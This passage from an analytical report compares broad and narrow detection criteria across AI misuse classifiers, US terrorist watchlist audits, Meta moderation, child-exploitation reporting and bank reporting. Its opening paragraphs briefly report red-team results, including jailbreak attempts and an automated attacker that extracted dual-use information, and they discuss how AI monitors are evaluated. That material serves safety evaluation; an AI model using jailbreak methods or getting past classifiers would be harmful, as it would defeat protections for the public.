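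Outside testers also found few failures, but they did not repeat the same test before and after the change. At launch, an external partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. In September, the testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of them, both dual-use. Both tests found so few failures that they would not reveal a modest loss of recall.

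A classifier's misses also matter more if the model behind it is less likely to refuse. Anthropic reported that in tests without the classifiers or product instructions, the model behind Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about biological weapons less well than its predecessor. The biology classifier may therefore have had more to catch in September than when Anthropic narrowed it in August. Anthropic found that its other safeguards reduced the problem.

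These changes all concern blocking, so they are weak evidence on whether broad categories overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic's posts about the June, July and August changes don't report how many blocked requests a person later read. The same narrowing could affect a review queue very differently. Suppose every biology flag went to reviewers who had far more alerts than they could read and took them in random order. If the number of flags fell by 85% but still exceeded their capacity, they could read a share of the queue more than six times as large. The classifier's recall could then fall to 15% of its earlier level before reviewers saw fewer severe threats.

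A blocking classifier has no such compensation. If it stops catching a tenth of weapons requests, those requests reach Fable 5, and only the model's refusals and Anthropic's later monitoring can still stop the people who sent them.

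## What do the error rates of terrorist watchlists show?

Anthropic has published little about how many dangerous requests a narrower classifier misses. Auditors of the US terrorist watchlist have checked for both missing suspects and people who should not be on it. Campaigners have used the audits to argue that the list is bloated, and politicians have used them to argue that it lets terrorists through.

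### How a name gets onto the watchlist

Until 2004, US agencies kept at least a dozen terrorist watchlists. The government then merged them into one, which the FBI manages through its Terrorist Screening Center (now the Threat Screening Center). GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how people are added to the list. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone it reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism. In international cases, the National Counterterrorism Center reviews the nomination, keeps the evidence in a classified database called TIDE, and passes the person's identifying details to the screening center. The FBI nominates domestic suspects directly to the screening center, which makes the final decision in both kinds of case.

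The No Fly and Selectee lists are subsets of the watchlist with stricter criteria. To put someone on the No Fly List, officials need reasonable suspicion, and the person must pose a particular kind of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft or on US territory. People on this list cannot board flights to, from or over the United States. People on the Selectee List, whose criteria are secret, go through extra checks at the airport. In 2009 about 400,000 people were on the watchlist, according to Newsday, and an estimated 4,000 of them were on the No Fly List.

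### Four kinds of error

A watchlist can go wrong in four ways, which people often conflate in public debate. The table gives one figure for each, from audits by the Justice Department's inspector general.

| Error | Example | Audit figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated record | A suspect's new passport number is missing | 38% of 105 records (2007) |
| Person who should not be listed | The FBI closed the case years ago | 59 of 101 people with out-of-date case labels (2009) |
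| Traveller mistaken for a listed person | Two people share a name | 43.4% of calls to the screening center (2003–2007) |
| Threat left off | An agent never nominated a suspect | 32 of 216 investigations (2009) |

The figures count records, people, phone calls and investigations, so they are not interchangeable, and none is an error rate for the whole watchlist. A broader list will tend to include more people who do not belong on it and cause more cases of mistaken identity. People disagree about whether it also leaves off fewer threats.

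Mistaken matches show the base-rate problem described earlier. An official who finds a possible match calls the screening center, whose staff compare the details. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General counted more than 99,000 such calls between December 2003 and May 2007. The match was right in 53.4% of them and wrong in 43.4%, and staff could not settle the rest. By 2007, officials were screening about 270 million people a month. If they had screened that many throughout the period, only about one check in 250,000 would have led to a mistaken call, yet almost half of all calls were mistaken. A correct match confirmed that the traveller was the person on the list, but didn't show that the person belonged there.

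### The audits of 2005, 2007 and 2008

The inspector general's 2005 audit found missing names and inaccurate records, and made 40 recommendations. Inspector General Glenn A. Fine told a Senate committee in 2007 that the screening center had started in a hurry and relied on staff lent by other agencies, who generally stayed only 60 to 90 days (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*).

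The 2007 audit found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of 105 records that had already been through the center's routine quality checks. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General explained that the auditors chose the records by judgment instead of at random, so the 38% cannot be applied to the other 700,000 or so.

The auditors found virtually no errors in a sample of records from a special review of the No Fly List. The sample seems to have contained only 15 records, so it could easily have missed a moderate error rate. Still, the contrast with the full watchlist suggests that staff have time to check a short list properly. The full watchlist was growing by more than 20,000 records a month, and the auditors doubted that the center could finish its record-by-record review on schedule.

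The same audit found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had not reached the officials who needed them. Five were missing from the database that feeds the screening systems, and seven had not gone to every system they should have. The center had itself discovered the other eight in a batch of 2,682 records that no screening system was receiving. In that batch, 2,118 records should not have been on the watchlist, but the audit traced the omissions to faults in the databases and in how staff handled records, not to the records that didn't belong on the list.

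The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) shifted the focus from the screening center to how the department's agencies nominated suspects. The FBI did not always update records with new information or remove them when it should have, according to findings quoted in JURIST's *FBI submitted inaccurate data to terrorist watch list* (2008). Field offices also often submitted incomplete or inaccurate nominations. The inspector general examined the effects of these problems the next year.

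### What the "35 percent" measured

The best-known error rate comes from *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The auditors obtained a list of 68,669 identities that the FBI had supplied to the watchlist, and 23,911 of them (35%) belonged to FBI cases without a current terrorism label. Some of those cases were unrelated to terrorism. Others were terrorism cases that the FBI had since relabeled, and a few of those were still open.

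The auditors then checked whether a sample of people belonged on the list. Of 101 people with such labels at three field offices, the FBI could justify keeping 39, 59 should have been removed, and three were special cases such as a faulty data import. Of 39 records from FBI headquarters, 31 belonged to closed cases or to people whose listing nobody could explain.

If these samples were typical, between 58% and 79% of the 23,911 identities should not have been on the list. That is about 20% to 28% of everything the FBI had supplied, rather than the full 35% that these identities made up. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and the auditors did not check the remaining 65% in the same way.

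Most of these records were correct when the FBI created them. The 59 people had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after they should have come off it. Two had died. Officials had encountered ten of the others a total of 49 times, once at the White House, where the person had an appointment with the President.

The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, read the audit differently. The group's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* (2009) quoted its Washington director, who thought the audit strongly suggested that "hundreds of thousands of people are being wrongly identified as terrorists."

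The watchlist then held 1.1 million identities but only about 400,000 people, because each alias has its own record. Thirty-five percent of the identities is 385,000, but 35% of the people is 140,000. An estimate of hundreds of thousands of people requires treating an out-of-date label as an error, assuming that other agencies' records were as bad as the FBI's, and counting aliases as people. The audit's samples suggest a figure of 14,000 to 19,000 identities among the FBI's records, which is probably fewer than 10,000 people.

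The 35% figure leaves out another group of records, on which the ACLU had a stronger case. An FBI official estimated that the bureau had nominated about 50,000 military detainees for the watchlist from fingerprints taken in Afghanistan and Iraq. Many of these nominations came with little or no explanation, and the FBI had no formal process for removing them. The number of people who did not belong on the watchlist could therefore have been much higher than the samples suggest.

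A newer figure could be misread in the same way. GAO found that between December 2021 and September 2023, Americans and permanent residents made 289 complaints about travel problems that involved the watchlist. The government removed 88 of these people from the list (31%), moved 9 to a less restrictive part of it, and found that 21 had never been on it. But people who complain are not a random sample of those listed, and most listed people never learn that they are. Some of the 88 may also have been rightly listed until their circumstances changed.

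### Suspects missing from the list

The 2009 audit also looked for people missing from the watchlist. FBI policy was to nominate everyone under investigation for international terrorism and everyone under full investigation for domestic terrorism. The FBI failed to do this in 32 of the 216 investigations the auditors sampled. It left out 35 people, and another agency had listed only one of them. In at least three of these cases, someone with a matching name entered the country while the suspect was off the list.

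The FBI was slow even when it did nominate suspects. It missed its own deadline in 74 of 95 cases, and those nominations took 42 days on average. Before the late nominations led to listings, nine people whose names matched those of the suspects tried to cross a US border.

This is a rare estimate of recall for a security system, which was possible because the auditors had a separate list of people who should have been on the watchlist. But it measures recall only for FBI suspects, many of whom were presumably harmless, and doesn't cover terrorists the FBI had never heard of.

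Both sides of the political argument found support in the audit. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the FBI had been late to remove people in 72% of closed cases, while Senator Charles Grassley warned that poor record keeping could let terrorists into the country.

The list had too many people on it and too many omissions because the FBI was bad at both removing and adding names. A badly set threshold for suspicion could explain one of these problems, but not both. Agents used the same form to add and remove names, and some forgot it, had never had the training, or did not know that the rule covered domestic cases. According to Courthouse News, a later audit found no suspects whom the FBI had failed to nominate, although delays remained. The FBI could evidently fix the omissions without narrowing its criteria.

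The audits give critics of broad lists some support. The inspector general warned that obsolete records can make it harder to recognise a real match, because an old entry may resemble a current one. Duplicates can also cause mistakes, because an official may rely on one record and overlook a fuller one. Both problems could plausibly hide a threat, but the auditors did not count any threats that officials missed because of them.

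### Two short lists or the whole watchlist?

The closest test of narrow against broad watchlists concerned airline passengers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to check passengers against only the No Fly and Selectee lists, although the 9/11 Commission had recommended using the government's larger set of watchlists. Congress asked for a review of the risk, and the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *Role of the No Fly and Selectee Lists in Securing Commercial Aviation* (2009).

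The reviewers started with people with a terrorism-related record whom border or visa officials had encountered between June and August 2007. They removed anyone already on one of the two short lists, along with most of those whom border officers had admitted without incident, which left 156 people. The reviewers read the intelligence on each person in TIDE and asked whether that person should have been on a short list, first under the 2006 criteria and then under the revised 2008 criteria.

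They had doubts about two people, which the screening center resolved. They concluded that nobody whose record they could find met either set of criteria or posed a threat to aviation. On this evidence, checking every passenger against hundreds of thousands more people would have caught no one in the sample who should have been on the short lists.

There are good reasons to doubt that the short lists were as complete as this implies. The reviewers mainly applied the lists' own criteria, so they could check whether officials had followed the rules but not whether the rules were right. They also relied on intelligence the government already had. They could find no record of some of the 156 people, and others had been added to a short list after the encounter, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that nobody qualified. The published version blacks out how many people were in each group.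 Even if the 156 were a random sample, finding no threats among them would be consistent with a true rate of almost 2%.

The review also found that the No Fly criteria had left a critical gap in aviation security until June 2008. It recommended that TSA consider restrictions on another group of people, whose description is also blacked out. TSA agreed only in part, citing privacy among other concerns.

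Agencies also used the full watchlist alongside the short lists. Consular officers checked visa applicants against nearly all of it, excluding entries for US citizens and permanent residents, and border officers and police used large parts of it. TSA could also check passengers on a particular route against the full list if it had intelligence about a threat there. The review is therefore better evidence for combining a broad list with a narrow one than for using only a narrow one.

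### Quiet Skies

TSA also watched for dangerous passengers who were not on any watchlist, through its Quiet Skies programme. It used rules based on intelligence and travel patterns to choose passengers for extra screening, and from 2018 it sent air marshals to observe some of them in flight. In November 2020, Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA had not properly planned or managed the programme and had no measures to show whether it worked.

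The department ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. It put the cost at about $200 million a year and noted that the programme had not stopped any terrorist attacks. That is a poor test, because attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good programme might go years without stopping one. But TSA had no better evidence on whether the programme worked. It could have measured how often the rules picked out people whom investigators later judged dangerous, and compared that with the rate for randomly selected passengers.

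### The Detroit airliner bomber

On 25 December 2009, five months after the review of the short lists, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. Abdulmutallab's name was in TIDE but not on the watchlist or either of the short lists.

Until then, the controversy had been about diverted flights and passengers mistaken for suspects, as Krouse and Elias (2009) noted five days later in *Terrorist Watchlist Checks and Air Passenger Prescreening*. Now the complaint was that the lists had missed someone. Checking passengers against the whole watchlist would not have flagged him, because he was not on it. Checking them against TIDE would have, but it would also have flagged many people who were not suspects, since TIDE includes some suspects' spouses and children.

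GAO found that the intelligence agencies never nominated him for the watchlist because they had failed to link the information they held about him. A White House review in January 2010 reached a similar conclusion. The main failure was therefore in how the agencies handled information. Narrow criteria may also have contributed, since he might not have qualified for the No Fly or Selectee list even if an agency had nominated him. Travelers United, a passengers' group, pointed to GAO's remark that the White House review had also raised questions about the criteria for those lists.

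Homeland Security officials told Congress that border officers had noticed his record while he was in the air and planned to question him when he landed. The officers had identified him using a broad source of information, but they were responsible for who entered the country, not who boarded the plane.

The government responded by broadening the watchlist. It finalised new nomination guidance in July 2010, and agencies began to submit more information, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012). Agencies also told GAO they were worried about the growing volume they had to process. An FBI spokesman quoted in HuffPost's *No-Fly List Maintained By FBI Includes Double The U.S. Citizens Since 2009* put the No Fly List at 20,000 people, twice its size before the attempted bombing. That implies about 10,000 people in late 2009. Newsday had given a figure of 4,000 in May of that year, so the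 growth may have been even larger.

Airport checks now also cover more of the watchlist. According to GAO, people on the Expanded Selectee List meet only the ordinary standard of reasonable suspicion but may face the same checks as people on the Selectee List. These figures don't show whether the broader lists caught more terrorists.

### Tamerlan Tsarnaev's trip to Russia

Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in April 2013, was on the watchlist. Two official inquiries in 2014, one by four inspectors general and one by the House homeland security committee, examined how he had travelled to Russia and back without anyone questioning him.

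Russia's security service warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev in March 2011. The FBI looked into him, found no link to terrorism and closed the matter in June. The Russians then sent a similar warning to the CIA, which had him added to the watchlist that October. But the entry had a different spelling of his surname and the wrong date of birth, and it did not produce a match when he flew from New York in January 2012. A separate customs record alerted an officer to the trip, but according to the House committee, customs officials gave other travellers higher priority that day. When he returned in July, border officers admitted him without further inspection.

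The watchlist already included Tsarnaev, so narrow criteria were not to blame. The wrong details in his record had the same effect as leaving him off. Looser matching might have caught him, but it would also have stopped more innocent travellers with similar names. During this period, TSA was tightening its matching to reduce mistaken identity, by comparing full names, dates of birth and gender. Stricter matching can miss people whose records contain errors like the one in Tsarnaev's.

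In January, officials had an alert about a real threat but gave him low priority and spent their time on other people. This is the closest either case comes to an overloaded queue. But officials had ranked their alerts, as a well-run review team would, and the FBI's finding gave them little reason to put him near the top. As with the Tumbler Ridge account, someone had already reviewed his case and judged it not serious enough. It is also unclear what officers would have learned by questioning him 15 months before the attack.

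### From lists of people to classifiers of requests

A watchlist contains people whom somebody already suspects, so it cannot catch an attacker who has never attracted attention, whereas a classifier can flag a stranger's first message. When an agency broadens a watchlist, it adds particular people, and an official can in principle check the evidence against each one, but a wider misuse category covers anyone who asks about the subject.

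Classifiers also avoid some of the watchlist's worst problems because they score each request afresh, with no closed cases to remove and no aliases to confuse. These problems return once a company keeps records about users. A note that someone once asked about explosives can become as outdated as an FBI case from 2003, and a banned user can come back under another name. The company would need rules for when such notes expire, and the 2009 audit suggests that staff will neglect removals unless somebody checks.

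A published error rate for an AI monitor would be as easy to misquote as the 35% figure from the watchlist audits if it combined harmless requests with trivial breaches of policy.

An AI company could run a better version of the test that Homeland Security's inspector general attempted. It could apply a broad monitor and a narrow one to the same past traffic, then take a random sample of the conversations that only the broad one flagged. Reviewers could judge each conversation by the harm it might lead to, rather than by the narrow monitor's policy. The sample would have to be large, because even if reviewers found no severe threats in 3,000 conversations, there could still be dozens among tens of thousands of extra daily alerts.

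## What happened when content moderation and legal reporting duties were broadened or narrowed?

The watchlist audits counted errors but rarely showed how those errors changed when the criteria changed. Content moderation and legal reporting duties allow better comparisons, because companies and legislatures have broadened or narrowed them and kept publishing figures. Meta narrowed what its automated systems look for, while Congress expanded what online companies must report about child sexual exploitation. US and Italian authorities pressed banks to report more suspicious customers, and some US states required every adult to report suspected child abuse.

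### Meta's narrower enforcement

Meta's automated systems used to look for nearly every kind of content that Facebook and Instagram forbid. In January 2025 the company decided to narrow their search to illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and to rely more on user reports for the rest. It also relaxed its rules on hate speech, which narrowed the definition of that category.

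Wrongful removals fell by half soon after Meta cut back its content moderation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Total removals also fell by as much as 50%. If both fell by half, the share of removals that were wrong did not change, so the early improvement may reflect less enforcement rather than better judgment.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly US enforcement mistakes had now fallen by more than 75%. By the third quarter, mistakes worldwide had fallen by more than 90%, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta also published its precision for the first time, reporting above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. Meta probably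 became more accurate, since mistakes seem to have fallen faster than removals, but there is no precision figure from before the change for comparison.

Meta prefers to measure its wrongful removals as a share of everything users post. That share was less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so this is consistent with the roughly 53 million wrongful removals that Particle.news lists for the same period.

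Meta estimates how much harmful content remains by sampling what users see and calculating prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The table shows its estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 0.06% | |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
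| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The estimate more than tripled. Users may have seen more violent posts, or the retrained reviewers may have labelled more posts as violent, and outsiders can't separate the two effects without the labelled samples. The measured prevalence of hate speech also depends on the rules. It falls when Meta permits a kind of insult it used to forbid, even if users see just as many insults.

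Some of Meta's explanations suggest that automated detection still matters for the less severe categories. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall in violent content at the end of 2025 to changes in automated detection. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used large language models to find posts that its other systems had missed.

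Critics objected to the policy from both sides. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* described Meta as "spinning the changes as a victory" in its first report after the announcement. Elon Musk, who owns X, complained that Meta still banned people for misgendering others, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Neither complaint concerns the severe violations that the narrower enforcement was meant to prioritise.

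Meta's figures give little information about those violations. In the last quarter of 2025, its platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US authorities' clearing house. Over 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images, and over 2 million concerned abusive photos and videos. These counts, like OpenAI's totals of police referrals, can't show whether detection has improved.

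The case is good evidence that a company can make fewer mistakes by enforcing less, but not that it catches more of the severe violations as a result. Prevalence estimates can't show that either, because the worst content is too rare to appear reliably in a random sample of views.

### The CyberTipline

Meta sends its reports to the CyberTipline, which is run by an American non-profit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material there, and NCMEC passes reports on to the police. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

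In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers, company staff and employees of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) about the system for reporting online child sexual abuse. The researchers found that the number of reports overwhelmed investigators, but thought the deeper problem was that officers could not tell which ones to pursue first. Two reports might each describe someone who uploaded a single abusive image, yet one could lead nowhere and the other to a person who was abusing a child. Companies often left out details that might have helped officers choose between reports.

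These interviews are evidence that the queue contains severe cases that nobody can easily pick out. They do not show how many children the police failed to reach, or whether that number would have been different under a narrower reporting duty.

Congress broadened the duty the same year with the REPORT Act, which required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children as well as abuse images. The Act also raised the fines for failing to report and made companies keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators more time to get to a case. Both new categories are severe, so adding them could raise the share of reports that are severe, but the higher fines give companies a reason to send doubtful cases.

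Reports connected to generative AI grew much faster than reports overall. NCMEC counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information anyone could act on. Without them, the 2025 count would still have been roughly 400,000, about six times the 2024 count.

Amazon had been scanning the data it uses to train AI models. The entire company made only 64,195 reports in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). The head of the CyberTipline called the 2025 volume an outlier and asked where the data had come from.

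Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that Amazon's first 380,000 reports that year were all matches to abuse images already known to investigators, and none involved an AI-generated image. Journalists, lawmakers and researchers had taken the total as a sign that AI-generated abuse images were spreading rapidly.

According to NCMEC, the reports did not include usable information about an offender or a victim, so they could not help the police find anyone even if every match was correct. A monitor can therefore have perfect precision in a severe category and still only add to investigators' work.

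The reporting form also made reports harder to sort. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that companies tick the same box for an old image found in training data, a new AI-generated image, and a text prompt asking for one. It argues that NCMEC should change the form so that companies can distinguish these cases. That would help investigators without broadening the duty to report.

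The labels matter because some of the other AI-linked reports described people who might be dangerous. More than 7,000 reports involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 involved users who had uploaded files to try to generate it. Together they made up about 2.5% of the 1.5 million reports. Amazon's reports could have crowded them out in a shared queue, but NCMEC could identify Amazon's reports by their sender and set them aside. The published totals therefore don't show that Amazon's reports hid any offender.

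### Why banks might "cry wolf"

Economists have studied how fines like those in the REPORT Act affect reporting by banks. A US bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, which forwards it to law enforcement. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious customer, but not for reporting an innocent one. AmSouth Bank, for example, paid $50 million for missed reports.

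Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled mathematically what happens when these fines rise. In the model, a bank handles a transfer that has a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a high (suspicious) or low signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to pay to file a report.

Investigators see whether the bank reported a transfer, but not which signal the bank received. They decide how much effort to put into reported and unreported transfers, and more effort makes them more likely to learn whether a transfer involved laundering. If they find laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

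A bank with a low signal knows that the transfer is probably innocent. It will still file a report if the fine it risks by staying silent is larger than the cost of reporting:

chance of laundering given a low signal × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. If it reports only high signals, it files 1,080 reports, and 90 of them concern laundering. The other 10 laundering transfers are among the 8,920 it doesn't report.

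In the model, investigators put effort into each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. If they have a 50% chance of learning the truth about a reported transfer, they have only about a 0.67% chance (1 in 149) for an unreported one. A transfer with a low signal has about a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering. If a report costs $50, filing one on such a transfer becomes worthwhile when the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds about $6.6 million.

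Above that level, the bank reports everything. The table compares the results.

| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Transfers that investigators resolve | 600 | 600 |
| Laundering cases they uncover | 45 | 6 |

Investigators learn the truth about 600 transfers either way, but they uncover far less laundering when the bank reports every transfer, because the reports no longer help them choose which ones to investigate. They uncover six cases, the same number as if the bank reported nothing. Reporting everything is therefore worse than having no reporting system, because the bank pays for monitoring and 10,000 reports that give investigators no information.

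A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 a transfer, the bank in this example would rather risk a fine below about $106,000 than monitor. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore increase at first and later fall. Takáts calls this pattern an "Information Laffer curve", after the theory that very high tax rates can reduce revenue.

Based on the model, Takáts recommends lowering excessive fines or charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators would already be looking harder, so a bank that didn't report a transaction would be more likely to face a fine, and the same fine would push it to over-report.

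The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that investigators learn only whether the bank filed a report. If the bank could attach a reliable score, investigators could start with the highest-scoring reports, and extra reports with low scores would do little harm. Real suspicious activity reports are about three pages long, so they contain more information than the model allows, but someone has to read them to find it. An AI company's reviewers may have an advantage because many classifiers give a score, though it may not reflect severity.

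An AI company's incentives may also resemble a bank's. The public is more likely to hear about a killer the company failed to report than about a thousand pointless referrals to the police, so the company has reason to refer doubtful cases even without the threat of a fine.

### Did pressure on banks produce better reports?

Takáts tested the model on US data up to 2004. Fines and restitution increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

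FinCEN, which received the reports, also warned in 2005 that banks were protecting themselves from regulators by filing them whether or not they thought a transaction was suspicious. It expected this to harm the work of police and intelligence agencies if it continued.

The pattern fits the model, but it is weak evidence that the extra reports caused the decline in prosecutions. It is a single rise and fall in one country, and the attacks of September 2001 changed what investigators worked on during that period. The prosecution figures also cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they might leave out a drug trafficking conviction that a bank's report helped secure.

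Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied what banks did after inspections by the authorities. They compared the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). This should cancel out anything that affected all banks equally, such as a recession.

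Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, which suggests that greater pressure led banks to find more worth reporting as well as to file more defensively.

Takáts's model is consistent with both results if American fines were past the peak of the curve and Italian pressure was still below it. This makes the model hard to refute, because it predicts that more pressure will help in some cases and hurt in others. To use it, a regulator would need to know which side of the peak it was on before changing the fine.

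Another Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), examined the years after Italy stopped relying on fixed criteria in 2009 and asked banks to judge risk themselves. The reform was meant to reduce useless reports, but the researchers concluded that false reports probably increased between 2009 and 2012. They also concluded that banks missed less laundering, which would be the trade-off that defenders of broad monitoring hope for. However, they inferred this decrease from their model and did not observe the missed cases.

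The same kind of reform had different effects in the Netherlands and the United States. A 2009 comparison by Unger and van Waarden, cited by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, found that over-reporting fell and report quality improved in the Netherlands, while the opposite happened in the United States. Similar rules can therefore produce very different sets of reports, depending on what the people applying them expect to happen if they miss something.

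### When every adult must report child abuse

All US states require people who work with children, such as teachers, doctors and police officers, to report suspected abuse. Some extend the duty to every adult, a policy called universal mandatory reporting. Legislators often propose these universal laws after a scandal. Eight states considered them within a year of one prominent child sexual abuse case.

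A universal reporting duty leaves the definition of abuse unchanged but requires many more people to report it. An AI company would do something similar if it kept its misuse categories but added a second, less accurate detector for each. Supporters hope that neighbours and relatives will notice children whom professionals never see, while critics worry that weak reports will take investigators' time away from children in danger.

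*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared places with and without a universal duty to report suspected abuse. It used national records of 204,414 children reported only for physical abuse in the 2013 fiscal year. The records came from 43 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and 15 of these 45 places had a universal duty. A report counted as confirmed if child protection staff found enough evidence to conclude or suspect that the child was a victim.

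| | No universal duty | Universal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Children reported | 120,791 | 83,623 |
| Reports from nonprofessionals | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| Confirmed reports | 13.9% | 11.9% |

Places with a universal reporting duty did not have significantly more reports or confirmed victims per child. In those places, relatives, neighbours and other nonprofessionals made a larger share of the reports, and those reports were less reliable. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the children and their families, a nonprofessional's report had about a 1 in 8 chance of being confirmed if it was voluntary, but less than 1 in 15 if the law required it.

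Ho and colleagues also found that places with more reports tended to have more confirmed victims, with or without a universal duty to report. Places with more abuse would have more of both even if extra reports uncovered nothing, so this finding doesn't show that more reports uncover more abuse, though defenders of broad reporting could read it that way.

The study covers a single year, so it can't show what changed when a state introduced the duty. States also had very different standards for confirming abuse. Wyoming confirmed 1.4% of its reports and Missouri 71%, partly because Missouri had dropped reports that it failed to investigate within 90 days. The law varied only among 45 places, but the researchers treated each child as a separate observation, which can make a chance difference between states look statistically significant.

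Later research supports the finding that a universal duty to report has little overall effect, but not the finding that it makes reports less reliable. Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation*, used 2019 data and a method that accounts for the grouping of children within states. They found no direct link between a universal duty and either the number of reports or the chance that a report was confirmed.

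Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024), an earlier brief by the same team, found that in states with a universal duty, investigators were less likely to confirm reports of neglect alone than reports that included other maltreatment. People may find neglect harder to recognise, or may mistake poverty for it. The brief measures accuracy by whether investigators confirmed a report, which is close to measuring precision. It doesn't measure recall, because the records don't include children nobody reported.

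Ho and colleagues cite a study that compared large counties in 2000 and 2010 and found that reports of physical abuse rose significantly under a universal reporting duty, while the number of confirmed victims did not change. They also cite studies that linked universal duties to more confirmed neglect. Broadening the duty may therefore have helped identify neglect but not physical abuse, the problem that reporting laws originally targeted.

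Day, Tach and Mihalec-Adkins found in 2022 that states that expanded reporting duties, centralised the handling of reports and hired more staff had 32% more reports of child maltreatment but 5% to 6% fewer confirmed ones, according to a summary in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026). The average report was therefore almost 30% less likely to be confirmed.

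The number of confirmed cases could have fallen because weak reports used up investigators' time, as critics would expect, or because centralised offices applied a stricter standard before confirming a case. These states changed several policies at once, which makes the cause hard to identify. They also hired staff, which should have made overload less likely.

Luo and colleagues were more favourable to broad laws. They sorted 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico into four groups according to 411 features of their child protection policies in 2021. The group with the weakest reporting duties had the most repeat maltreatment, at 1.74 children per 1,000. The rates in the other groups ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and the group with strong duties and broad definitions of maltreatment had the lowest.

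That group of states also made the most use of "alternative response", which offers help to lower-risk families without a formal investigation. These families may never be recorded as confirmed cases, so a state can have fewer recorded victims without having less abuse. Strong reporting duties may have protected children in these states, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of alternative response.

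Texas and Arkansas recently narrowed their child maltreatment reporting systems by banning anonymous reports. In the following year, referrals fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Supporters of such bans consider anonymous reports frivolous, while opponents cite research that they save children's lives. The decline is compatible with both views, because referral totals don't distinguish frivolous reports from those about children in danger.

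### Comparing the evidence

The cases differ in how well they isolate the effect of breadth and in how close their measures come to severe threats.

| Case | Best comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company's own figures before and after the change | Mistakes, removals and the prevalence of mostly minor violations |
| CyberTipline | Yearly totals and interviews | Number of reports and whether anyone could use them |
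| Bank reports | Inspected and uninspected Italian banks, before and after inspection | Number and quality of reports |
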